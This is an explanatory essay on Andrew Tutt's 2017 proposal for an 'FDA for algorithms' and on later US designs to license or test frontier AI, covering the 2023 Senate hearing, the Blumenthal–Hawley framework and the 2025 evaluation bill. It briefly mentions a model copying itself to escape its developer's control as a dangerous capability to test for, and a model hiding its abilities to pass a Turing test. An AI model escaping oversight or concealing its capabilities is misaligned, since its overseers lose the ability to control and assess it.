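# Andrew Tutt's "An FDA for Algorithms" and later proposals to license frontier AI

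## What Tutt proposed in 2017

An "FDA for algorithms" is a proposed government agency that would examine certain computer systems before anyone could sell them, much as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines new drugs. A company may sell a new drug in the United States only after the FDA accepts its evidence that the drug is safe and effective. This requirement, called pre-market approval, puts the burden of proof on the seller. Since 2023, when the idea was discussed for AI at a Senate hearing, politicians, academics and advocacy groups have designed several versions of it for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These versions differ on what triggers a review, when a developer needs permission, what the developer must prove and to whom, whether the federal rule overrides state law, and what the regulator can do after approval.

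Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms*, published in the *Administrative Law Review* in 2017, sets out an early and detailed design for an agency to regulate algorithms. Tutt was then an attorney-adviser in the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the president and federal agencies on the law, but he wrote in a personal capacity. He had studied biomedical engineering before law, according to Arnold & Porter, his current law firm. He posted a draft in March 2016, years before the first popular chatbots, and drew his examples from the AI of that time, including programs that play Go and *Jeopardy!* and self-driving cars.

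### Errors that are hard to trace

Tutt defines an algorithm as any set of instructions that a computer can execute, and he thinks most algorithms need no regulator. He worries about machine learning, in which programmers train a system on data instead of writing out its rules. He compares two chess programs. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, judged positions by more than 8,000 features, most of which its programmers had chosen and weighted by hand. Giraffe, a program from 2015, worked out its own features in 72 hours of training on games against itself, and it judged positions about as well as the best hand-built programs. When a hand-built program goes wrong, a programmer can go back through its instructions to find the fault, but a trained program has no such list of instructions to check.

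Tutt gives two examples of failures that are hard to explain. IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players at *Jeopardy!*, answered "Toronto" to a clue in the category "U.S. Cities". Its engineers had several explanations, including that Watson gave little weight to category names and that some American towns are called Toronto, but they could not settle on one and had no ready way to teach Watson not to repeat the mistake. In the second example, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a tractor-trailer, and its driver died. The sensors may have missed the trailer, the software may have mistaken it for an overhead sign, or the brakes may have been at fault. Tutt concedes that the algorithm may not have failed at all. This uncertainty is itself a large part of the problem for a regulator or a court.

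Tutt distinguishes predictability, which is how easily people can know a system's outputs in advance, from explainability, which is how easily they can explain those outputs afterwards. A system that lacks either can be called opaque. Tutt argues that drugs are opaque too. Pfizer was developing Viagra for heart disease when it found that the drug treats erectile dysfunction, and a drug's side effects are hard to foresee because the body's chemistry is so complex.

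Opacity matters legally because liability requires a fault and someone responsible for it. Tutt sees three obstacles. First, courts know roughly what negligence means for a person but have no settled idea of what it means for an algorithm, and a self-driving car might even cause one crash in order to avoid a worse one. Second, the source of a harm may be impossible to find. If a hiring program rejects too many women, the cause could be a programmer's mistake, prejudice in the training data, or chance. Third, even when the cause is known, several companies may share the blame, since one can write the code, another sell the training data, and a third adapt the result for a purpose the other two didn't foresee.

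### The five types

Tutt's agency would first classify algorithms by predictability, explainability and general intelligence, and would leave the great majority alone. Tutt gives a scale to show how the classification might work.

| Type | Nickname | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "White Box" | Entirely deterministic: a fixed set of instructions |
| 1 | "Grey Box" | Not deterministic, but easy to predict and explain |
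| 2 | "Black Box" | Has emergent properties that make it difficult or impossible to predict or explain |
| 3 | "Sentient" | Can pass a Turing test, which Tutt equates with reaching or exceeding human intelligence |
| 4 | "Singularity" | Capable of recursive self-improvement, that is, of producing learning algorithms better than itself |

Tutt calls this "a possible qualitative scale of algorithmic complexity", and he is right to be tentative. The scale measures two different things, since the lower three types differ in opacity and the upper two in ability. "Sentient" is also a misnomer, because the description concerns intelligence rather than feeling. Determinism is a poor test of opacity, because a trained neural network can give the same output every time for the same input and still be hard for its builders to understand.

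More important for later proposals, Tutt never says which type on his scale needs approval. The agency would scrutinise only "the most opaque, complex, and dangerous types", but danger is not one of the scale's three criteria. In discussing approval, he refers to certain algorithms "slated for use in certain applications". An opaque algorithm would presumably need approval if it ran the power grid but not if it recommended films. Approval therefore depends on a combination of opacity, use and possible harm, and Tutt leaves Congress or the agency to decide how much weight to give each.

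### From guidance to a veto

The mildest role Tutt considers for the agency is setting standards. It would classify algorithms, issue guidance on testing, suggest ways to build in explainability from the outset, and offer rules of thumb for dividing liability among coders, distributors and users. Tutt sketches three performance standards. A self-driving car would have to be safer than the average car of 2012. A stock-trading algorithm would have to come with a forecast of its own volatility, made with 95% confidence and reported to investors. A program that screens job applicants could not underrepresent any protected group by more than 20%, a figure he takes from federal hiring guidelines.

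At the next level up, the agency would require disclosure. Tutt takes his range of disclosure options from *The Black Box Society* (2015) by Frank Pasquale, a law professor who later made his own licensing proposal. Disclosure can be cursory or thorough, go to a small group of outside experts or to the public, and happen immediately or years later. A light version would have a third party certify the code or the training data and keep both secret. A heavier one would make companies publish technical details, even those that state law protects as trade secrets.

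Tutt ranks pre-market approval "among the most aggressive positions" the agency could take. Under the proposal in the abstract of an earlier version of *An FDA for Algorithms*, the agency could keep any algorithm off the market until trials had proved it safe and effective. The published article limits this power to "certain classes" of algorithms. For those, the company would have to show that its algorithm is safe and effective for the specific use for which it seeks approval, and that it has taken satisfactory measures against harmful misuse. The agency could also approve an algorithm with conditions. Tutt's example is a cruise-control algorithm approved only for highways. Using it in town would be "off-label", the term for giving a drug for a purpose the FDA has not approved. Off-label use could bring legal penalties, as could marketing an unapproved algorithm.

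Permission comes late in this scheme, before distribution, sale or deployment. A company needs none to build or train a system.

### What the driving standard would demand

The self-driving standard is the only one in the article precise enough to calculate how far a car would have to drive to meet it. Tutt would require a developer to show, with 95% confidence, that its car has fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles.

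Take the best case, in which the test car never has a fatal accident. If such accidents happen at random and at a constant rate, the chance that a car with a rate of exactly 1.13 gets through *m* hundred million miles without one is e^(−1.13*m*). The developer has to drive far enough to push this chance down to 5%:

e^(−1.13*m*) = 0.05, so 1.13*m* = ln 20 = 2.996, and *m* = 2.996 / 1.13 = 2.65

That is about 265 million miles. A thousand cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would take more than five years to drive that far. A single fatal accident raises the requirement to about 420 million miles. Even a car twice as safe as the benchmark would average about 1.5 fatal accidents in 265 million miles, and would have only a 22% chance of finishing with none.

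The standard's limit of 80 injuries per 100 million miles is easier to test. Injuries are about seventy times as common as fatal accidents, so 3.7 million miles without one would be enough to show compliance. The arithmetic therefore doesn't rule out a performance standard, but a regulator can learn less from trials before release when the harm is rarer and more serious. Tutt leaves room for other evidence, since the agency would work with each applicant on studies that would satisfy it. He does not say what those studies would be, or whether a company that changes its software in the third year would have to start again.

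### Why a single federal agency

Tutt argues that courts act too late and are too blunt. Lawsuits and bad publicity correct most dangerous products at a tolerable pace because buyers can see what hurt them. But an algorithm may do small harm for a long time, or grave harm very rarely, and both kinds of harm are slow to detect. State judges would adapt the common law irregularly, and fifty state regulators would produce what he calls a checkerboard of standards for products that by nature cross state lines.

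Tutt favours preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, but does not draft a clause for it. He expects developers to welcome protection from local rules and later lawsuits, and he wants to stop states from undercutting the agency. Preemption would be a concession to industry, because people injured by an approved algorithm might lose the right to sue in state court. Tutt does not discuss what those people would get in exchange.

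Tutt gives more attention to the alternative of leaving cars to the highway regulator, drones to the aviation regulator and so on. He argues that the same learning algorithm might one day drive a car and fly an aeroplane, and two agencies could then judge it by different standards without learning from each other. A common objection is that federal agencies pursue narrow missions, chase headlines and treat similar risks differently. Tutt replies that dividing the work among many agencies makes each of these faults worse. He is less consistent about how the new agency would work with existing ones. In one place he says it would add value even if they kept primary jurisdiction over their own technologies, and in another he says it must have "ultimate authority" over algorithmic safety in every product. The second version is a much stronger agency, and creating it would have meant taking powers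 from regulators with allies in Congress.

Tutt draws openly on earlier proposals. In *An FDA for Financial Innovation* (2013), Eric Posner and Glen Weyl proposed that a regulator approve new financial products before sale. They argued that a safety agency makes most sense where understanding how a product fails takes expertise, where evidence of failure arrives late and is unclear, and where failure does great damage. Tutt adapts these conditions into complexity, opacity and dangerousness. He takes the case for combining scattered powers from *Making Credit Safer* (2008), by Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren. They found that bank regulators had little interest in using their authority to protect borrowers, and that the Federal Trade Commission wanted to protect them but lacked the authority. Their remedy became the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and Tutt suggests the same structure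 for his agency, with one director, protected from dismissal, who can make rules, enforce them and decide cases. He adds in a footnote that an appeals court had just held such a directorship unconstitutional, so the agency might need a commission instead. He admits that concentrating this much authority invites regulatory capture, the tendency of an agency to serve the firms it regulates, but thinks the alternative is more likely to be incoherence and inaction.

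Tutt also acknowledges a debt to Ryan Calo's *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014). Calo's commission would have pooled expertise and advised other bodies, but it would not have made rules about the use of robots, "at least not in any initial incarnation". So Tutt took the idea of a central body of experts from Calo, and the power to say no from financial and drug regulation.

### The lesson of the FDA

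Tutt uses the history of drug regulation to answer readers who think a new agency is premature or that regulation is harmful in itself. The Food and Drug Act of 1906 set rules on purity and labelling but let almost anyone sell almost any medicine without proving it was safe. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved sulfanilamide, an effective but foul-tasting antibacterial drug, in sweet-tasting diethylene glycol to make it easier for children to swallow. The company did no toxicity tests. Diethylene glycol is poisonous, and more than a hundred people died, most of them children. In 1938 Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required drugs to be reviewed before sale.

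The new law still let doctors give patients an unapproved drug in any quantity, provided they called it an experiment. An American company used this gap to hand out tens of thousands of doses of the sedative thalidomide before applying for permission to sell it. The FDA held up the application for a year because the evidence was weak. During that year, it emerged that thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children worldwide and a handful in the United States. Congress then put strict controls on drug trials.

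Tutt sees a pattern of crisis and response in this history, and asks Congress to act on algorithms before the crisis. The history supports his view that people come to accept such an agency once it has protected them. But it also suggests that Congress is unlikely to act early, since by his own account it extended the FDA's powers only after people had died. The 1937 disaster is a weak parallel for algorithms. The FDA already knew that diethylene glycol was a poison, and any simple test would have shown it, so the deaths came from carelessness rather than opacity. Thalidomide is a better parallel, but the harm in America came from experimental use before approval. Tutt's design leaves open how to prevent such harm, because his agency would have no say over experiments. Test cars collecting their 265 million miles on public roads would be in much the same position as those tens of thousands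 of doses.

### A frontier model on the scale

The upper types on Tutt's scale were speculative in 2017. He described self-improving algorithms as a fear of futurists who look twenty to forty years ahead, and as "probably a long way off". Today's frontier models are a harder test of the scale than any system available to him then.

Large language models are clearly black boxes, which makes them at least Type 2. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) gives direct evidence for Type 3. It compared several systems over 1,023 games in which people chatted by text for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time, then said which was the human. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a shy young person who knows internet slang, was judged to be the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than the real people it competed with. Without the persona, the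 figure was 36%. Under Tutt's definition, a page of instructions that any user could write would therefore move the same model from Type 2 to Type 3.

Among the baselines, ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules and belongs near the bottom of the scale, won 23% of its games. GPT-4o, a far more capable system, won 21% without a persona. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and is not a direct test of intelligence. Interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and a witness's lack of knowledge was one of the better signs that the witness was human. A model may therefore have to hide its abilities to pass. Tutt's description of Type 3 systems as having reached human intelligence does not hold, and a regulator who relied on it would be measuring humanlikeness instead.

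The boundary of Type 4 has also become less clear, because by late 2026 AI systems were doing a growing share of the research that goes into their successors. Tutt's definition treats self-improvement as something an algorithm either can or cannot do, so it doesn't account for a system that does a third or half of the work.

The scale probably could no longer distinguish one frontier model from another. All of them are opaque, any of them might pass a Turing test with the right prompt, and all can contribute something to AI research. The scale still separates a frontier model from a spam filter, which is roughly what Tutt intended, but it would not help an official decide which of two new models needs closer review. The remaining criteria are use and danger, and use is also difficult to apply. Each of Tutt's performance standards assumes a task with measurable results, such as miles driven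 or job applicants compared, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use for which its maker could prove it safe and effective.

### Reception before 2023

Arnold & Porter, Tutt's law firm, describes the article as "a foundational work in the emerging field of algorithmic regulation". The firm has reason to praise its own lawyer's work, and the early record is more mixed. The comparison with the FDA spread quickly, but often without Tutt's name.

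The British mathematician Hannah Fry used the phrase in a 2018 interview that Nautilus published as *We Need an FDA For Algorithms*. She compares the current state of data and algorithms to the time when anyone could sell coloured liquid as a cure. She argues that ordinary people cannot check the code themselves and that a professional code of conduct would be too weak, so a government body must weigh benefits against harms while protecting the owners' intellectual property. This is close to Tutt's reasoning about expertise, but Fry does not mention him or say what would trigger review or what a company would have to prove.

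A year later Mark Nitzberg, the executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, and Olaf Groth made a narrower case in *WIRED*. According to CHAI's summary, *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019), they argued that algorithms that choose people's news can change what those people want, and have fed political radicalism. An FDA-like body should therefore run "digital clinical trials" before such a system reaches billions of users. This harm is to society and builds up slowly. Tutt had worried about slow harms, but the standards he worked through are based on counts of crashes, losses and rejected applicants. The summary does not mention him either. Harvard Business Review's *We Should Test AI the Way the FDA Tests Medicines* (2021), by the philosopher Carissa Véliz, borrowed mainly the FDA's method, randomised controlled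 trials. These would show whether a predictive algorithm has found a cause or only a correlation, which it might then turn into a self-fulfilling prophecy.

*Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell, 2017) took the opposing view. It argued for "permissionless innovation", under which an invention should go ahead unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm, and society can deal with problems as they arise. Tutt had anticipated the objection that it was too soon to regulate, and replied that technology was moving so fast that "too soon" would become "too late" almost immediately. Neither side had much evidence about how quickly harm would occur, and the dispute is over who should carry the burden of proof until there is more.

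The more searching criticism came from Solow-Niederman (2020), who wanted more public control of AI. In *Administering Artificial Intelligence*, she judged that an "FDA for algorithms" or a "federal robotics commission" would be "of limited utility in constructing enduring governance solutions". She names no one in her abstract, but the two agency names she quotes match Tutt's title and Calo's, and she comes closest of these writers to answering Tutt directly. She gave her reasons in a podcast interview, UCLA Institute for Technology, Law and Policy's *Holding Algorithms Accountable* (2020). Drugs take years and much capital to develop, while algorithms can appear much faster, so a drug-style review would slow the whole field. A drug also keeps its composition after approval, whereas companies constantly revise algorithms, and have to, because predictions become inaccurate when the data behind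 them are out of date. She called the tension between advance approval and a properly dynamic algorithm irreconcilable, and preferred to regulate the input data.

Her point about speed is weaker against Tutt's proposal than it seems, because she was rejecting the FDA model as an overarching solution for all algorithms, and he had proposed approval only for the riskiest. Her point about updates does apply to his proposal. His agency would approve a particular algorithm for a particular use and could punish departures from that use, but Tutt doesn't say in the article how much a company may alter an approved algorithm before it becomes a new one.

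## The 2023 Senate hearing and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework

The comparison with the FDA reached Congress on 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on rules for AI. The witnesses were Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman and Marcus both wanted a new agency that would issue licences. Their proposed licences differed, and only Marcus modelled his on the FDA.

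### Altman's licence to build

Altman suggested that the government might require licences and tests for the "development and release" of models above a certain capability threshold. Tutt's proposal required approval only before release, so licensing development would go further. When Senator John Kennedy asked for specific rules, Altman described an agency that would license any effort above the threshold and could revoke the licence. Before release, a model would also have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities. His example was the ability to copy itself and escape its developer's control. Independent auditors would check compliance.

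Senator Lindsey Graham wanted to model such an agency on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He pointed out that companies need a licence from the commission to build a nuclear power plant and must follow its rules on how to build it. He wanted an AI agency that could put a company out of business by withdrawing its licence. Altman agreed, and when Senator Peter Welch later compared an AI system to a reactor, Altman called the comparison "a great analogy".

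The choice of analogy affects when a company needs permission. A reactor can be dangerous before it sells any electricity, so the regulator has to control construction. A nuclear-style licence therefore suits people who think that training a model could be dangerous. Altman said OpenAI saw no such danger in training its next model, but that this might change. He was less clear about what a developer would have to show at that stage. At one point he spoke of standards "that a model needs to pass before training", but a model cannot be tested before it is trained, so a regulator could examine only the developer's plans, security or earlier models.

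Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold would lie. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing power used in training, with a limit that would change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, which he thought would be harder to define but more accurate, and suggested the ability to help create new biological agents or to change a person's behaviour or beliefs. Marcus had already told the senators about an unpublished study in which opinionated language models changed their users' views, so under a threshold based on persuasion, models already on sale might have needed a licence. Yet Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he did not want licensing for what models could do at the time.

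Altman was more cautious in writing. In his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements". The two differ, because an agency that only registers models may have no power to refuse one. In *Questions for the Record* (2023), his answers to senators that June, he supported registration, disclosure and licensing for future models more capable than those already shown to be safe. He listed drug manufacturing, air travel, power generation and banking among the industries that need licences. Licensees "could be required" to assess risks before deployment and adopt strong security. He left open how to define the models and how to protect smaller firms from unnecessary rules.

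### Marcus's safety review

Marcus's first recommendation to Kennedy was "a safety review like we use with the FDA prior to widespread deployment". A developer would have to make a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the product's benefits outweigh its harms, and qualified outside scientists would judge it. Like Tutt, Marcus would make the developer prove its case before distribution, but he would base the requirement on the size of the release. He was worried about products that reach 100 million people without outside review. In *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023), he proposed that small research releases should need little more than registration, while examiners of larger releases could demand more data and further safeguards.

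Marcus also suggested that a company might release a system to one million or ten million people before releasing it to a hundred million, so that problems would be found sooner. This would work well for harms that grow with the number of users. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in a million, independently of the others, a release to a million people has a 63% chance of causing at least one case, and a release to ten million is almost certain to cause one. Someone would still have to notice the case and trace it to the chatbot. A staged release offers much less protection if a single user could do enormous damage, for example with a biological weapon, because the first case may already be a catastrophe.

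Marcus's second recommendation was a "nimble monitoring agency" that would follow products after release and could recall them. He said he would have temporarily withdrawn Sydney, Microsoft's chatbot, after it advised a journalist to get a divorce. He thought the United States probably needed a Cabinet-level organisation, because there were so many risks, and they required so much expertise and coordination. In his written answers he offered the FDA's organisation chart as a starting point, with a commissioner at the top and directors for different kinds of AI or different risks. He repeatedly said he was not an expert in designing agencies.

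### Montgomery's case for regulating uses

Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, which IBM calls "precision regulation". In her written *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023), she compared AI to a wrench, which can assemble a desk or an aeroplane. The rules for desks and aeroplanes depend on what people use them for, and hardly at all on the wrench. Under her proposal, companies would assess the effects of their riskiest systems, test them for bias and attest that they had done so, without having to wait for anyone's approval.

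Graham asked whether the country needed an agency to regulate the technology, and Montgomery replied, "I don't think so". She was less firm about licences for AI tools, saying "some of them, potentially, yes". She also told Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine the need for a specialised monitoring agency. A week later, she firmly opposed a new regulator in *Why a single AI regulator just won't work* (2023), an article in The Hill. She argued that a new agency would take years to create and would lack the expertise in railways that the Federal Railroad Administration already has. She proposed a central body of AI experts, similar to Calo's robotics commission, that would advise existing agencies but not regulate.

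In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (2023), Montgomery also asked for federal preemption of state laws that address similar concerns, and for enforcement by agencies instead of private lawsuits. Tutt had expected such protection to make his agency acceptable to developers, but IBM wanted it without an approval process.

Hirono pointed out that the same AI tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, which is the main difficulty with regulating uses. Rules about uses can still punish the person who commits the fraud, but they give a regulator little basis for examining a general-purpose model before release, when nobody knows all its uses.

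### Resemblance without citation

Nobody at the hearing mentioned Tutt or used the phrase "FDA for algorithms". His name does not appear in Altman's written statement, which has 50 references, in Montgomery's written statement, or in the written answers all three witnesses later gave to senators.

The resemblance is strongest in Marcus's answers. He called current systems opaque because "we don't really know how they function, or how to predict" what they will do. These are roughly Tutt's two components of opacity, explainability and predictability. Marcus gave opacity as a reason to regulate, but no one at the hearing suggested using it to decide which systems need review. He came closest in a copyright proposal, under which "pure black box systems" that could not identify their sources and pay the creators would lose legal access to copyrighted works after perhaps three years. That rule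 would apply to systems because they are opaque, but its purpose would be to pay artists, and no agency would review a product's safety.

Marcus also shared Tutt's doubts about courts. Hawley suggested that instead of creating an agency, Congress could give people harmed by AI a federal right to sue, and Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more. These similarities are weak evidence that Marcus had read Tutt, because by 2023 several writers had compared AI regulation with drug regulation, and that comparison is likely to lead anyone to propose trials, outside reviewers and approval before sale.

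### Thierer and Chilson's objections

Opponents of licensing soon began using the phrase "FDA for algorithms", which nobody had used at the hearing. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who had helped write the 2017 case for permissionless innovation, criticised both the licence and the agency in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023), also without naming Tutt.

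They argue that Congress should create an agency only to supply expertise that the government lacks. They accept that AI has a common core of technical knowledge. But deciding how far to regulate AI in policing or music requires knowledge of those fields, and existing agencies already know their own fields. An agency responsible for every use of AI would become "a shadow legislator". Tutt had argued for pooling expertise because one learning algorithm might serve several industries.

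Both sides are partly right. Judging whether a hiring program is fair mainly takes knowledge of hiring. But a model's ability to help someone make a pathogen doesn't depend on which industry buys it, so judging that takes knowledge of the model. The objection is therefore strong against the agency Marcus imagined, with separate directors for chatbots and driverless cars, and weaker against one that licenses only a few frontier models.

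Thierer and Chilson also expect regulatory capture. They argue that an agency devoted to one industry shares that industry's interest in avoiding disruption, and that established companies that help write the rules can raise their rivals' costs. Tutt had accepted this risk in order to avoid incoherence and inaction. Marcus warned the senators about rules that only large companies could afford to follow, and Altman said the pressure should fall on companies such as OpenAI and Google rather than start-ups. A high licensing threshold would spare small firms the cost, but it might make capture more likely, since an agency with only a handful of licensees would depend on them for much of its information and probably for many of its recruits.

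Their last major objection is that companies update AI systems weekly or even daily, so a formal audit could be out of date before it was finished. Solow-Niederman had made much the same point in 2020. Altman's written answers suggest a partial solution. He wrote that OpenAI tested completely new models extensively and slightly altered ones less, and sent models with significantly greater or more novel capabilities to a safety board. A regulator could use similar tiers, but it would have to decide what counts as a small change, which OpenAI was deciding for itself.

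### The framework of September 2023

Four months after the hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley made a licensing regime the first item in their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, an outline published by Senator Blumenthal's office. Both had expressed doubts about regulatory agencies. Hawley complained at the hearing that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". Blumenthal warned that an agency without money and scientific expertise would be no match for the companies' scientists. He also said that government regulation had produced five failures for every success, and included the FDA in that judgement.

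| Question | Answer in the framework |
|---|---|
| What triggers review? | Developing a sophisticated general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, or a model for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition |
| When does a developer need permission? | No clear answer, though developers would have to test models before deployment |
| What must the developer prove? | That it has programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and the reporting of adverse incidents |
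| Who decides? | An independent oversight body, which could audit companies seeking licences |
| Does federal law override state law? | No answer, but state attorneys general might share in enforcement |
| What happens after approval? | Incident reports, a public database, enforcement by the oversight body, and private lawsuits |

The framework's two licensing triggers combine rival positions from the hearing. The trigger for general-purpose models resembles Altman's position, except that the senators named a model already on the market, while he wanted to license only later ones. The trigger for high-risk situations is closer to Montgomery's concern with uses and to the role of use in Tutt's design, but neither trigger depends on how opaque a model is.

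Both triggers needed much more detail before a company could know whether it had to register. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that Congress would have to define key elements of the scheme before anyone could license AI developers. In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the plan, also asked for specific criteria to identify the high-risk systems that need a licence.

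The burden of proof departs further from the FDA's approach, which is to judge the product itself. Under the framework, an AI company would have to show that it maintains four required programmes, but it could run them all well and still produce a dangerous model. The senators required testing but set no standard for a model to meet, and they did not say whether the oversight body could refuse a licence because of a bad result. They also did not mention withdrawing a licence, the power that Graham and Altman had both wanted.

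The senators wanted people harmed by AI to be able to sue, and wanted Congress to make clear that AI companies cannot use Section 230, the law that protects internet platforms from liability for what their users post. Tutt had hoped to spare approved products much of this litigation. Hawley feared regulatory capture, and a right to sue would give injured people some protection if an agency failed. To guard against capture, the senators also proposed strong conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff. They did not say how Congress would pay for the scientific expertise that Blumenthal had called essential.

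### From licence to compulsory testing

On 29 September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which has no independent licensing body. The Secretary of Energy would have 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. According to the bill's summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the program would offer standardised and classified testing. Developers would have to take part and hand over materials on request. According to PolicySoup's *S. 2938 (119th) Bill Overview*, these could include code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

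The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would take about 116 days to perform that many. The senators chose the measure that Altman had called the easiest but perhaps not the best. They also dropped the separate trigger for high-risk uses, so a facial-recognition system would need no evaluation unless its training took more than 10^26 operations.

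Commentators disagreed about whether the bill still amounted to a licence. Nextgov called it an approval framework, and Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, also described it as requiring the Energy Department's approval. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted that the bill gives the department no formal power to regulate developers, but argued that the duty to provide information, backed by penalties, amounted to regulation in practice. The penalty supports the view that the bill requires testing but not approval. A company would pay at least $1 million a day if it deployed a covered model without taking part in the programme, but the reported terms include no fine for deploying a model that did badly in the tests.

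Each year the department would send Congress detailed recommendations for federal oversight of advanced AI, leaving Congress to decide whether to create a real licence. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracker. Chemical Facility Security News noted that the bill provides no new funding, so Blumenthal's 2023 warning about resources could apply to it.

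Hawley pursued liability in a separate bill, the AI LEAD Act, with Senator Dick Durbin. It would classify AI systems as products so that people could sue over harm the systems cause (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). The evaluation bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. In June 2026, LegisLetter's tracking page for the bill, *S. 2938*, still listed that referral as the latest action.

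## Academic and advocacy designs for an "FDA for AI"

In the year or so after the Senate hearing, academics and campaigners tried to develop the FDA comparison into a working design, or to explain why it might fail. Several cited Tutt, but only briefly. In 2024 the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, called an FDA for AI "an old idea" and dated it to 2017. Tutt's article is the first of seven entries in the institute's list of people who had discussed the idea, and the entry quotes his comparison of complex drugs to black-box algorithms.

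Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, remarked in the draft *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that Tutt's "more general" proposal had been around for some time. The published paper that followed, Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024), cites Tutt's proposal once, as an example of "FDA-like" institutions. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) lists Tutt in a footnote among earlier writers on approval for AI. These passages credit Tutt with the general idea but do not discuss his five types or his performance standards.

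### From disclosure to justification

Frank Pasquale, whose range of disclosure options Tutt had borrowed, later called for more than disclosure. In *From Transparency to Justification*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2022) proposed that the law should presume high-risk models unlawful until their developers justify them by showing that they are not unfair, discriminatory or inaccurate. They conceded that this might seem unworkable when firms of every size already used AI, and suggested starting with the largest firms' most troubling practices.

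The later version, Malgieri and Pasquale's *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023), proposes licensing as the legal instrument. Its abstract, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *Regulating AI* (2023), argues that regulators have relied on acting after harm occurs, while vulnerable people with little or no recourse have suffered foreseeable harms. It says quality control before deployment could have prevented some of them.

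These proposals base regulation on the risk to people, whether or not anyone can explain the system. For example, a hiring program might follow one written rule that marks down applicants from certain postcodes. It would sit at the bottom of Tutt's scale because it is transparent, but its developer would struggle to justify it.

### What makes drug approval work

Carpenter and Ezell make the FDA comparison precise by defining "approval regulation," in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes a further step, such as releasing a product, and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take that step. Tutt's proposal meets this definition, which requires both testing and a veto. President Biden's 2023 executive order does not, because it made some developers report test results but gave no one a veto. The evaluation bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025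 also falls short.

The testing and the veto reinforce each other. The regulator usually demands more evidence than a firm would gather for itself, so the firm runs more experiments, which cost far more than the regulator's decision. Drug companies also earn the most from their newest products, so even a profitable company wants to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next product.

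This arrangement requires the regulator to be able to identify the product and the firm, know roughly which harms to look for, watch the tests, and notice if someone develops a product in secret. It does not require the regulator to fully understand how the product works. Tutt compared algorithms to drugs because both are hard to understand, but the FDA can approve a drug without fully knowing how it works because thousands of patients take the same molecule for the same illness and doctors record the results. Trials can show the effects of a product that nobody fully understands, as long as the product and its use stay the same.

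### A product with no single use

A self-driving system meets these conditions fairly well. It has one task, its maker can freeze a version for testing, and every mile adds to the same record. A frontier model is much harder to define as a single product, because its developer or a customer can change its behaviour by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of data) or extend its abilities by building other software around it. Carpenter and Ezell ask which of these changes creates a new product that needs its own approval. The answer also determines what regulators can learn from an accident, because they can pool reports only from sufficiently similar products.

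Carpenter argues that a broad definition of a regulated model could cover so many products that overstretched inspectors would miss dangerous ones, while a narrow definition could let dangerous models escape review. Models that can build other models would make the problem worse. He suggests agreeing on standard evaluations for a standard set of models, adapting those evaluations to variants, and looking separately for new risks.

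That would help define the product but not its use. Tutt's agency could limit cruise control to highways, but people use a chatbot for tasks as different as writing a poem, calculating taxes and learning chemistry. Approving it for "answering questions" would allow nearly everything, while approving it for a short list of purposes would forbid most of what people buy it for. In medicine, professional standards and lawsuits also restrain doctors who prescribe a drug off-label. Carpenter and Ezell note that comparable institutions for AI are only beginning to form.

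### Harms without probabilities

Carpenter explains the next difficulty with a simple insurance model, the compound Poisson process. Let *N*(*t*) be the number of harmful events up to time *t*, and let *Y*ᵢ be the cost of the *i*-th event. The total harm is

*X*(*t*) = *Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + … + *Y*_*N*(*t*)

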